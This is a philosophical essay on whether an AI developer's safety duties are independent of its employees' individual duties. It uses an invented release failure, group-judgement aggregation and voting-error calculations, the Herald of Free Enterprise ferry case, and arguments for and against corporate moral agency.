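# Whether an AI developer's safety duties are independent of its staff's individual duties

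## What it means for a company's duty to be independent

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models and decide when the public may use them. A model that goes out too early can hurt people who have never dealt with the company, so it is common to say that the company has a duty to keep the public safe. That sentence is ambiguous. It may mean that the company itself owes something, whatever its employees do or don't owe, and a duty of that sort is an independent duty. Or it may be a short way of talking about the people inside: the company "has a duty" only because particular engineers, managers and directors have duties or have done wrong. In that case the duty is derivative. The difference matters most when a release goes badly and nobody in the building seems to have done anything wrong. (A "developer", below, is the company or group of companies that trains a model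 and decides on its release. Its "staff" are all the people who work there, chief executive included.)

### A release that nobody got wrong

Pelham, an invented developer, is about to release a new model. An evaluator runs every test on her list for dangerous abilities, the model stays well below the danger threshold on all of them, and she truthfully records a pass. A product lead then prepares the version that customers will get. He connects the model to a web browser and a tool for running code, and he checks that both work and keep customers' data private, which is what Pelham's release procedure requires for tools. The chief executive receives the pass and the product lead's checklist, asks the questions the procedure requires, gets honest answers, and signs off on the release.

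The evaluator tested the model without the tools. With them, it could break into a hospital's computer network for anyone who asked, and someone asked it to within a week. Pelham's records showed that the tests covered only the bare model and that customers would get the tools, but these facts were in different files, and nobody had the job of putting them together. The people who wrote the procedure had left years earlier, and it had been sensible for the weaker models of that time.

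In most real cases somebody, perhaps the chief executive, should have checked whether the procedure was still good enough. Suppose that she did check, and that competent outside reviewers went through the procedure that spring and had no reason to object. It is then unclear which of the three, if any, failed in a duty.

Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap, meaning that the individuals involved deserve less blame in total than the wrong seems to warrant. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards at the ferry's operator, Townsend Thoresen, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. This case is messier than Pelham's because List's point is only that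 the blame fell short, so some of the company's staff may still have been at fault.

It doesn't follow from a gap that the company must fill it. List explicitly rejects this inference, with the example of a stampede in a town centre in which people get hurt although the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, so no one is to blame. Pelham's release may be a similar case. Anyone who thinks it is different has to say what a company has that a crowd lacks. The usual answer is that a company can be a group agent, an organisation whose procedures give it goals and judgements of its own and let it act on them.

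### Duty, responsibility and liability

"Who failed?" also combines three questions. Duty concerns what someone must do. Responsibility, as philosophers mostly discuss it, concerns whom it is fair to blame afterwards. Legal liability concerns whom a court can make pay.

In *The Tripartite Model*, the opening chapter of a book on group duties, Collins (2019) takes a duty to be a moral requirement to do something or to bring something about. Whoever has the duty should presume that it settles what to do. A weightier duty can override it, but regret is still appropriate when that happens. On this account, someone can break a duty without being to blame. In Collins's example, a person puts poison in a friend's drink, reasonably believing that the poison is gin. She has broken her duty not to poison her friend and owes an apology, though nobody should blame her. A bystander who knew the truth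 could rightly have knocked the poison out of her hands. There may also be blame without a broken duty. *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) rejects the principle that a group is collectively responsible only where it has broken a collective duty.

The gin example complicates the Pelham case. If duties depend on all the facts, including those that nobody could have known, then the chief executive broke one by releasing a dangerous model. Collins calls duties of this kind objective. An evidence-relative duty is, roughly, what a person's objective duty would be if their evidence reflected all the relevant facts. When we say that the three employees did nothing wrong, we must mean it in the evidence-relative sense, that each did everything we could ask of someone who knew what they knew. A fair comparison would then judge Pelham by what Pelham knew,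 and it isn't obvious what Pelham knew when the relevant facts were in two files that nobody read together.

Liability doesn't always accompany duty or blame. A parent company that guarantees its subsidiary's loan has to pay if the subsidiary can't, even if the parent did nothing wrong. A person may also be entirely to blame for a harm that no law covers.

The literature's loose vocabulary causes confusion. In *Corporate Moral Responsibility vs. Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hess (2025) uses "moral responsibility" to discuss what firms owe to those around them, which the scheme above would call "duty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) uses "forward looking" responsibility for something close to duty, namely what we can expect a group to do to remedy a harm and prevent its return. But according to the same entry, most philosophers who write about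 collective responsibility mean the backward-looking kind, blame.

List's gap, for instance, is a shortfall of blame. Collins warns against deriving a theory of group duties directly from a theory of group blame, since duties seem to inform decisions about what to do, while blame is a judgement on what someone has already done. So an argument that it is fair to blame a company needs a further step to show that the company had a duty.

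### Legal personality

The law treats a company as a person, which might seem to answer the question already. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, lets every corporation own property, make contracts, incur liabilities, and sue and be sued in its corporate name. It also gives the corporation "perpetual succession", so the corporation normally continues when its shareholders and staff change. If Pelham's evaluator, product lead and chief executive all resign the day after the break-in, the hospital can still sue Pelham. Corporations can also commit torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), but unlike people they can't vote, hold public office or be jailed, as Schane points out in *The Corporation Is a Person*.

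None of this settles whether Pelham has moral duties. In *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, Gindis traces the word "person" to the Latin for an actor's mask, and argues that a legal person is anything that can have legal relations, such as rights, debts and lawsuits, whether or not it is human or morally responsible. Early Roman law classed slaves as things, and in Britain and the United States married women could not own property or make contracts in their own right until nineteenth-century reforms. These people plainly had moral duties. If the law can withhold legal personality from them, it can presumably also grant it to things without moral duties.

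List justifies companies' legal rights by their usefulness, because firms could not do their work in society unless they could own property, hire and contract. This justification would hold even if companies could not have moral duties. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, whose view Gindis sets out and criticises, accepted these legal rights but held that all duties ultimately belong to individuals. They saw the firm as a legal fiction through which individuals contract with one another, and wrote that it "can no more be responsible than can a lump of coal".

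### Four tests of independence

"Independent" therefore has to mean more than "the company is a legal person". The word could mean several things, and it helps to test for each separately.

1. *Bearer*: is the company itself the one that owes? Pelham promises a hospital to report security faults within a day, and the promise still binds Pelham after the manager who signed it has left.
2. *Content*: does the company owe things that no employee owes? Pelham must test its models in the form that customers get, though nobody on its staff has a duty to see to that.
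3. *Breach*: can the company fail when no employee does, and the reverse? Pelham releases the unsafe model although all three did their jobs; in another year the evaluator skips a test, a colleague's routine re-run makes up for it, and the release is safe.
4. *Enforcement*: can someone hold the company to the duty without proof of an individual's fault? A regulator fines Pelham for the untested tools and never has to show who was careless.

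The bearer test is the easiest for a company to pass, but it does exclude some groups. Collins reserves duties for groups with their own decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. Bankers as a class have no such procedure, and each may want only their own bank to survive. The AI industry seems to lack one too, so on this view a claim that the industry has a duty to slow down can only be about what each developer owes, perhaps in response to the others. A claim about Pelham's duty doesn't have to be reinterpreted as a claim about its staff's duties.

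The content test has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a company's duty passes if no single employee owes all of what the company owes. Collins gives an example from politics. If Britain has a duty to shelter more refugees, no one person can have that duty, because not even the Prime Minister could discharge it alone. But someone who believes only in individual duties can accept that and say that each person owes a part. The strong reading rules out this reply because it also requires that the company's duty not be the sum of its members' duties. Pelham's duty to test the model together with its tools, if there is such a duty, passes on the strong reading, because the missing test was not part of anyone's duty.

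A company's duty passes the breach test if the company can fail in it while everyone on its staff does what they ought. In *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, Collins asks whether the duties of organisations such as Starbucks are identical to a collection of individual duties, and whether an organisation's failure implies that at least one member has failed. These questions are closely related. If Pelham's duty were just the evaluator's duty plus the product lead's plus the chief executive's, Pelham could fail only if at least one of them failed. So a duty that passes the breach test also passes the content test on the strong reading. The converse doesn't follow. A company might owe something beyond what its staff owe, yet be structured so that it never fails without somebody inside failing too.

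A statute could order both Pelham and its compliance officer to file the same safety report by 1 March, and fine each of them if the report is late, whatever the excuse. Pelham's duty passes on bearer, because Pelham owes the report in its own name, and on enforcement, because the regulator needn't prove that anyone was careless. It fails on content, because Pelham owes nothing that the officer doesn't, and on breach, because neither can be late without the other. Vicarious liability, an employer's liability for a wrong that an employee committed in the course of the job, is even less independent, because Pelham pays only when an employee has done wrong.

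The ferry disaster looks like the opposite case. A commentator whom List quotes complained that the law's "primary requirement of finding an individual who was liable" kept the company's sloppiness from having any legal effect. Suppose Townsend Thoresen had a duty to run a safe service, and its sloppiness breached that duty in a way that went beyond its employees' individual failings. Then the company's duty was independent in its bearer, content and breach, but not in its enforcement.

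For the moral question, I would therefore give enforcement little weight as evidence for or against independence. The law may only lack the right tool for enforcing a company's duty separately, and a legislature can make companies pay without proof of anyone's fault simply because that is cheaper to administer. Content and breach matter more because they would distinguish a company's duty from a list of its employees' duties.

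### Three positions

On one view, only people have duties. A "company's duty" is then shorthand for what its staff, directors and owners each owe, and if none of them did wrong, there was no breach at Pelham. Jensen and Meckling held this view, and *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) defends a similar view about blame.

Others hold that a company can have a duty of its own even where no employee has a matching duty. On this view, Pelham could have failed even though its three employees did not. List takes the corresponding view of blame and calls it collectivism.

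Another view, held by Collins, is that companies and people both have duties and that the two kinds are linked. When a company has a duty, each of its members has a "membership duty" to act within their role with a view to the company doing what it owes. On this view, finding that Pelham broke a duty leaves open whether that duty required more of the evaluator, the product lead and the chief executive than doing their jobs properly.

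## How a company can reach a decision its staff do not hold

If Pelham failed but its three employees did not, Pelham must have done or decided something that was not simply their doing. The philosopher Peter French gave a well-known account of how a decision can be a company's own. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: an organisation chart, which lays out the posts and who answers to whom, and rules for what counts as a decision of the company. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes this structure's effect as a "subordination and synthesis" of individual people's intentions and acts into a corporate decision.

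Pelham's organizational chart places the evaluator and the product lead below the chief executive, and its rules say that the company has decided on a release once she signs a form with the test results attached. Telling a friend over dinner that the model is ready would not count as a decision by Pelham. Once she signs the form, Pelham has decided to release the model, even if she signed because she wanted to go home and the product lead only wanted to be rid of the project. On French's account, Pelham's reason is not either person's motive but the one its policy supplies, that the model passed the tests.

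Critics objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their organization charts show. Two executives may decide on a release in a corridor and fill in the form afterwards. The objection is fair against a particular chart, but French could reply that the structure that matters is the one people actually follow.

A bigger limitation here is that when the chief executive has the last word, the company's judgement is just hers. French's structure explains how her act comes to count as Pelham's, but it doesn't yet give a case where Pelham judges one thing and most of the people deciding judge another. A committee vote can produce such a case.

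### Three votes on a release

Suppose a committee of three makes Pelham's release decisions. It may release a model only if the model's dangerous capability is below a set limit and its safeguards hold. Member A thinks both conditions are met. B thinks the capability is below the limit but the safeguards will fail. C thinks the safeguards will hold but the capability is over the limit.

| Member | p: capability below the limit? | q: safeguards hold? | Release? |
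|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views in the bottom row are not. If the committee votes on the premises and derives its decision from the results, p and q each pass 2–1 and Pelham releases the model. If it votes directly on the conclusion, release loses 2–1.

The problem first came up in law. List and Pettit (2002) borrow a legal example in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. A majority says yes to each question, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, since it can arise for any group that reasons from shared premises to a conclusion.

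When a decision depends on more premises, voting on each one separately can produce a result that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes 2–1, which commits the company to the sacrifice.

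The votes can also happen months apart. A political party might resolve in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then have to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority may have supported each decision, but the first two limit what the party can coherently decide in September. A company that has published a safety policy is in a similar position whenever a new model is ready.

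### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that majority voting is the culprit and that a cleverer rule would fix things. List and Pettit proved that this hope is mostly in vain. They ask for a rule that turns members' judgements on a set of linked propositions into judgements of the group. The group's judgements should be complete (on every proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). The rule itself should meet three conditions:

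- *Universal domain*: it works for any mixture of views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds a view, only how many do.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

If the propositions include p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q", no rule can do all of this.

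Nearly all of the proof is the case of a three-member committee. A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C accept that p and q aren't both true. Each proposition has two supporters, so a rule that considers only the number of supporters and treats all propositions alike must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, closure commits Pelham to "p and q", which contradicts the third proposition. If it accepts none, completeness commits Pelham to "p and q", which implies p, but Pelham has not accepted p. For larger odd-numbered committees, List and Pettit add pairs of members whose judgments cancel out. For even-numbered committees, they set up a tie between "p and q" and its negation.

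The same problem can arise when a group combines numerical estimates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. But the median estimates of output per worker and number of workers, €106,000 and 26 million, multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. A developer could get a similar inconsistency if it took the median of its experts' estimates of how many people will try to misuse a model, what share will succeed, and how many successful attacks to expect. Dietrich and List prove a more general impossibility theorem that covers such cases.

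### Ways out

Real groups do manage to reach coherent judgements, so they must be giving something up. List and Pettit go through the options.

Members' views could converge enough to prevent inconsistent majorities. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can stand in a line such that, on every proposition, all the supporters are to one side of all the opponents. A, B and C can't do this, because a different pair supports each of p, q and "not both", and in any order one of those pairs will be at opposite ends with an opponent between them. If C came to reject both premises, the order A, B, C would work, and majority voting would give Pelham exactly B's views, that the capability is fine, the safeguards aren't, and the model stays in. But discussion isn't guaranteed to produce such an order.

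The group could also drop anonymity and let one person decide, either always or only when the votes clash. List and Pettit think that many companies implicitly do this through their directors, whose authority a shareholder revolt can still overturn. This restores coherence, but if one person always decides, the company's judgement is again that person's. It also makes it easier to tell later who was responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees that, in settings like the committee's, only a dictatorship can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility, where, roughly, different people answer for different parts of the outcome. So if a developer uses a committee to stop any one executive from pushing a dangerous model through, responsibility for what the committee does may be divided or partly missing.

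Premise voting violates systematicity because it treats p and q differently from the decision to release. An ordinary checklist, like the one in Pelham's original procedure, works in much the same way. Each person vouches for one item, and nobody has to judge whether the whole thing is safe.

Premise voting requires agreement on what the premises are. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, point out that the result can depend on how far back in the reasoning the vote takes place. Suppose the safeguards hold if either a filter blocks dangerous requests or staff who monitor accounts catch the culprits in time. A trusts only the filter, C trusts only the monitoring, and B trusts neither. If the committee votes on "the safeguards hold", it says yes, 2–1. If it votes on the filter and the monitoring separately, it rejects each 2–1, and Pelham withholds the model. Whoever drafts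 the questions therefore has a good deal of power over the release.

Premise voting also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. B accepts p but opposes release, and sees that release is about to be approved. By voting against p, B defeats that premise 2–1 and blocks the release. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that members have no such opportunity when they vote only on the conclusion. According to Dietrich and List, a rule that accepts any combination of individually consistent views is open to this kind of manipulation whenever its result on one question depends on members' answers to other questions. They add that members may not take the opportunity, since they may not know how others will vote and may care about telling the truth.

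Another option is to leave some questions open, for example by accepting only propositions that a large enough majority supports. For three linked propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency, and in a committee of three that means unanimity. A, B and C agree on nothing, so the committee would have no view. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would be unable to get anything done. This is less of a problem for a release committee, since an unapproved model is not released. The last two options are to tolerate contradictions or to refuse to draw conclusions from what the group accepts. List and Pettit dismiss both because such judgements could hardly guide action.

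### Which way of voting makes fewer mistakes?

A developer presumably cares more about whether the committee is right than about elegance. Suppose that p and q each have a true answer, and that each member judges each premise correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other premise and of the other members. Bovens and Rabinowicz use a model of this kind for university tenure votes. The model rests on Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem: if independent voters are each right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than any one voter and becomes almost infallible as the group grows.

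A majority of three is right about one premise if all three members are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Take a safe model, for which p and q are both true. With premise voting, the committee releases it if the majority is right about both premises, which has probability 0.896² = 0.803. With conclusion voting, a member votes for release only if that member is right about both, which has probability 0.8² = 0.64, and at least two members must do so:

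0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.262 + 0.442 = 0.705 (after rounding)

So premise voting withholds a safe model about 20% of the time, and conclusion voting about 30%.

If p is true but q is false, premise voting wrongly releases the model when the majority is right about p and wrong about q, which has probability 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.093. Conclusion voting wrongly releases it when at least two members favour release. Each member does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the probability that at least two do is 0.16³ + 3 × 0.16² × 0.84 = 0.069. The same method applies when p and q are both false.

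| The model | Right decision | Premise voting gets it wrong | Conclusion voting gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both true | release | 19.7% | 29.5% |
| exactly one true | withhold | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| neither true | withhold | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Premise voting is the more permissive rule. It releases the model whenever a majority favours release, because that same majority accepts both premises. The two rules give different results only when the members split as A, B and C did, which happens about 10% of the time when the model is safe and 2.5% when one premise is false.

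Which rule is better then depends on how bad a wrongful release is. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the two kinds of error, measuring wrongful release by the case where one premise is false. For three members with a competence of 0.8, premise voting is better unless wrongful release gets more than four times the weight of wrongful withholding. The table gives the same ratio, 10 to 2.5. The weight has to reflect both how often unsafe models come before the committee and how much harm they do. Four to one doesn't seem extreme for a model that might shut down a hospital, so a cautious developer with a small committee has a decent case for voting on the conclusion. The case weakens as the committee grows. In Alabert and Farré's figures for eleven members, the rate of withholding a safe model is 2.3% under premise voting and 16.6% under conclusion voting, and the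 rate of releasing a model with a single false premise is 1.2% and 0.4% respectively. The break-even weight is then roughly eighteen to one.

Premise voting is also more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons, as Bovens and Rabinowicz prove. A committee may be right to withhold a model but do so because most members wrongly think its capability is over the limit, when the fault is in the safeguards. The public is safe for now, but Pelham's engineers will fix the wrong thing. Premise voting also puts the committee's reasons on record, where others can challenge them.

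All these figures depend heavily on members making errors independently. Members of a release committee will usually have read the same test report, and if the report is misleading, they will tend to be wrong together. If they share every error, the committee is no more accurate than one person. It withholds a safe model 36% of the time and releases a model with one false premise 16% of the time, whichever way it votes, and the dilemma never arises.

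It is an open question how often the doctrinal paradox arises in practice. List (2005), in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, suggests that it is likely under plausible conditions, whereas *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. Alabert and Farré explain that if both premises are true and the committee grows without limit, the probability of the paradox tends to zero when members' competence is above about 0.71 and to one when it is below.

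### Whose judgement is it?

One possible case is enough to make the philosophical point. Under premise voting, Pelham judges that the model may be released, while two of the three people deciding judge that it may not. Pelham's judgement also can't be worked out from the members' answers about release alone. Suppose C instead accepts p and rejects q. The members' answers about release stay the same (A yes, B no, C no), but only A now accepts q, so Pelham withholds the model.

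List and Pettit (2008) conclude in *Group Agency and Supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition. It depends on their whole sets of judgements. If Pelham's committee votes only on the conclusion, Pelham's verdict on release still depends only on what the members think about release. But Pelham can't be sure of staying coherent if it forms all of its linked judgements this way and treats all members equally and all propositions equally.

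Most members of Pelham's committee do not hold its verdict, which is enough to refute one simple view of groups. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, for whom saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that "all or most industrial workers are so minded". That account may be true of the working class, but it is false of the committee. A weaker version of it is still true, because the verdict follows entirely from the rule and what A, B and C think about p and q. List and Pettit accept this, and say that group agency is "nothing mysterious".

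An individualist can add that people chose the voting rule and can change it. B and C are a majority, so if they think the release is a mistake, they could vote to suspend the rule immediately. If they let the rule stand, the release seems to be their decision after all.

This reply is right about some committees. If B and C can change the rule and know what is about to happen, they can hardly deny having a part in the release. But the board may have written the rule, and its members may never have heard of this model. People can also choose a rule without endorsing every result it will give. And if the committee suspended premise voting whenever a majority disliked the outcome, it would in effect be voting on the conclusion again, and Pelham would be back to accepting p, accepting q and refusing to release. So the reply shows that people produced the company's judgement, and perhaps that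 some of them are to blame for it, but not that any majority of them shares it.

Still, a voting rule alone can't give a company such as Pelham a duty. A spreadsheet could collect A's, B's and C's answers and apply the premise rule as well as Pelham does, and nobody would think the spreadsheet owed the hospital anything. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an intentional agent as anything that has some equivalent of beliefs and goals and acts on them. List says that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting these conditions, and stresses that an intentional agent isn't automatically a moral one.

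## Whether a company can owe a duty in its own right

On List's account, a thermostat lacks the capacity to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on that judgement. It can heat an empty house all winter with no means of recognising the waste. Pelham's board, by contrast, can require the release committee to ask whether a model would hurt people outside the company, and to treat a "yes" as a reason to hold the model back. List sees no reason why companies couldn't have procedures like this, though whether a particular company has them depends on how people have designed it.

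### Conditions for being responsible

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit gives three conditions that make an agent "fit to be held responsible". It must face a significant choice, be able to recognise how good or bad the options are, and be able to choose on that basis. List uses a close variant, which adds that the agent must have the relevant information or reasonable access to it.

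Pelham can release the model, withhold it, or spend another week testing it with the tools attached, and a hospital's computers depend on which it chooses.

To judge these options, Pelham needs information as well as procedures. It was unclear earlier whether Pelham knew what its two files jointly implied, but List's condition partly avoids this problem because it requires only reasonable access to the information. Someone could compare the two files in an afternoon, which suggests that Pelham did have such access. But one could object that a company has access to a fact only if some person or procedure inside it was in a position to find it, and that Pelham had no such person or procedure.

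Control is trickier. List thinks it requires at least two things. The company must have had alternatives, as Pelham did. Its own judgement must also have made the difference to what happened, which rules out flukes comparable to a muscle spasm, such as an intern publishing the model by pressing the wrong button. Pelham's own policy made the difference, because the release would still have gone ahead if an equally careful colleague had replaced the evaluator, but not if the policy had required tests with the tools.

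These are conditions for blame, not for duty. Piovarchy (2023) says in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* that once we know a group agent can have duties, it is a further question whether it can be morally responsible for violating them. Still, it seems fairly safe to infer that an agent that meets Pettit's conditions can have duties. Duties are meant to guide action, so whoever has one must be able to understand it and act on it, and an agent that meets the conditions can do both. The conditions may even be stricter than duty requires, since a company that fails one of them, and so escapes blame, might still have duties.

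Some philosophers would object to an earlier step, saying that a company has judgements and goals only figuratively. List replies with an argument from the philosophy of science. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. That is roughly why we believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals and beliefs to them, and political scientists did the same for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. On List's argument, we therefore have provisional grounds for thinking that firms and states really have goals and beliefs.

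The weak point is the claim that we can't do without these explanations. Given enough time, someone could presumably explain Pelham's release by listing who wrote what in which file, and why. But a hospital that wants to predict whether Pelham will report a security fault has no such list, and will do much better by asking what Pelham has committed itself to. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit bases a later version of his case on the claim that companies are "conversable", meaning roughly that we can reason with them and expect them to live up to what they say.

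### Do the members control the company too much?

Manuel Velasquez has argued since the 1980s that companies aren't morally responsible for anything they do, because the people through whom a company acts are the ones who bring its acts about. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, develop this into a dilemma. When a company does harm, either some of the people who brought it about are to blame or none of them are, and we can't conclude in either case that the company is to blame.

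If some of a company's members are to blame, the company itself has an excuse, because it could not refuse what they put into it. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she can't help doing something terrible. They quote Pekka Mäkelä, who thinks it unfair to hold collective agents responsible because they are "too much at the mercy of their constitutive individual members".

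Björnsson and Hess (2017) answer this well in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*. A person's decisions also depend on events inside her, such as neurons firing, but she is still in control as long as her commitments and reasoning reliably shape how those events affect what she does. Similarly, a company's acts consist of what its members do, but at work the members mostly do what the company's plans and policies require, whereas the neuroscientist takes no instructions from her victim. Pelham's product lead checked the tools for privacy because the release procedure told him to, and he would have checked something else under a different procedure.

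The answer doesn't cover a case where the chief executive ignores the procedure and pushes a release through on a whim. She then does resemble the neuroscientist, and the release is more hers than Pelham's. So companies sometimes have this excuse, but Bhargava and Velasquez's argument works only if they nearly always have it.

Another worry is about where a company's values come from. List reports that Raul Hakli and Mäkelä deny moral responsibility to both robots and collective agents because of doubts about their autonomy. Many philosophers think that a person isn't responsible for acting on values that a manipulator has implanted in her. A company's founders deliberately install its goals, and it has no earlier self that could have resisted. If such a history rules out responsibility, no company is responsible for anything. One can accept that result, deny that responsibility depends on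 how an agent acquired its values, or hold that manipulation rules out responsibility but ordinary founding does not. The last option seems most attractive, because parents also deliberately instil values in children who have no earlier values to resist with, and those children grow up to have duties.

The other half of the dilemma concerns cases such as Pelham's, in which none of the people seem to be to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez tell a story about a mafia boss who plans to shoot a rival at a wedding. Before he can, his toddler shoots the rival dead with a gun the child thinks is a toy. The boss wanted the rival dead and the child isn't to blame, but the boss didn't commit the murder, because his intention didn't cause the death. Likewise, a company with bad attitudes is to blame for harm its members did only if those attitudes led them to do it, in the right sort of way.

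This is a fair demand, and Pelham's case meets it. The procedure led the evaluator to test the bare model and the chief executive to treat a pass as good enough.

Bhargava and Velasquez also complain that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses. If a company were to blame whenever it did harm for which no person was to blame, it could never be innocent. They challenge defenders of these theories to describe a group that does something bad but has an excuse, and whose attitudes aren't just its members' attitudes. They say no example comes easily to mind.

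The committee of A, B and C provides an example when premise voting makes it release a model that only A wants to release. Suppose an outside laboratory had forged the capability results so skilfully that no reasonable check would have exposed the forgery. C rejected the results, but C distrusts every capability test and couldn't have said what was wrong with this one. Pelham's decision went against most of its members' views on release and did harm, but Pelham has the same excuse as anyone else deceived by a skilled forger. List's information condition already allows for this excuse.

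Bhargava and Velasquez mainly argue against using companies as a model for the responsibility of AI systems, but one contrast they draw also bears on companies. They say a racist organisation would change if all its members reformed, whereas loan-approval software written by a racist programmer would go on discriminating after he reformed. List sees a closer parallel between companies and AI, and suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. Pelham's procedure supports his view. Nobody at Pelham needs to have believed that a browser and a code tool were harmless. The rule that left them out outlasted the people who wrote it, much like the programmer's software.

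### Companies can't feel guilty

Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar, objects that companies aren't appropriate targets of blame because they can't feel guilt. On her view, someone who can't feel guilt may be able to predict that others will punish them, but lacks the practical grasp of wrongdoing that blame requires.

Björnsson and Hess grant for the sake of argument that a full moral agent needs something like guilt, and then describe what guilt involves. A person who feels guilty believes that she is to blame for something, attends to it and regrets it. She is disposed to admit it, to accept the burden of making up for it, and to change her ways. At least part of this response is direct, meaning that it doesn't depend on a calculation that contrition will benefit her. Björnsson and Hess argue that companies can have "moral equivalents" of these states, which play the same role without necessarily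 being emotions.

We can find out whether a company's regret is direct by watching what it does. Suppose Pelham discovers that one of its models helped an attacker a year ago, and nobody outside the company has traced the attack to it. If Pelham follows a standing rule to investigate, tell the victim and offer compensation, even though silence would be cheaper, then its regret isn't just public relations. We would be right to doubt that its regret is direct if it apologised only after a newspaper had called.

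Björnsson and Hess don't see why the felt quality of guilt should matter if a company can do everything that guilt enables a person to do. An apology may still seem to mean nothing if nobody feels sorry, and they admit that some readers will take their conclusion as a sign that something is wrong with functionalism, the approach that identifies mental states by what they do.

List agrees that companies have no conscious experience, so he bases their rights only on their usefulness to people. On his view, companies can have duties to people even though people owe them nothing for their own sake. This also addresses Velasquez's fear that if we think of a company as a whole person, we will be tempted to sacrifice its members' interests to it.

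Sepinwall's objection is mainly about blame. It doesn't show that a company can't have duties, since a man who never feels guilty about breaking his promises still has a duty to keep them.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

The responsibility-gap argument starts with a harm for which the blame on individuals seems too small. Its best-known example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water poured in and it capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's page on the investigation, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987).

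Mr Justice Sheen led a three-month inquiry. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* reports that he blamed the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun by name. He also accused the company of "staggering complacency". In a passage that Francis Kean quotes in *Personnel Today*, Sheen wrote that the directors had not considered what orders they should give for the safety of their ships and did not properly understand their own duties.

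Prosecutors then charged seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries, with manslaughter. The company argued that only a natural person can commit manslaughter. It lost on that point, and the case proceeded on the basis that a corporation could be guilty of the crime, as Douglas reports in *Master or Servant*. But the trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge found too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including the captain. The prosecution dropped the charges against the other two.

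The court accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but prosecutors had to establish the company's guilt through the guilt of an individual. In our terms, the law gave the company only a derivative duty. So List isn't quite right to conclude that the law didn't recognise the company as something that could be responsible, and in effect treated the deaths like the result of a natural disaster.

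Bhargava and Velasquez set out and criticise a broader lesson that Pettit draws. Pettit expects that the blame on individuals will often fall short, because people in a company can be blamelessly ignorant of how their contributions will combine. He also warns that if companies are let off, people could set one up to do something bad and self-serving, and arrange for each of them to have an excuse.

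Bhargava and Velasquez think both points are confused. They argue that a bad event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear, and that people who set up a company to escape blame are to blame for doing so. They are right about such people, but Pelham's gap can arise without them. On their first objection, List also denies that a gap is enough to show that a company is responsible.

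David Copp has tried to make the gap do more work. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a company isn't a moral agent, so that nobody can blame it.
2. In some cases of corporate wrongdoing, everyone in the company has an excuse or a justification.
3. In such a case, nobody at all is to blame.
4. But it is implausible that nobody is to blame.
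5. So the company must be a moral agent after all.

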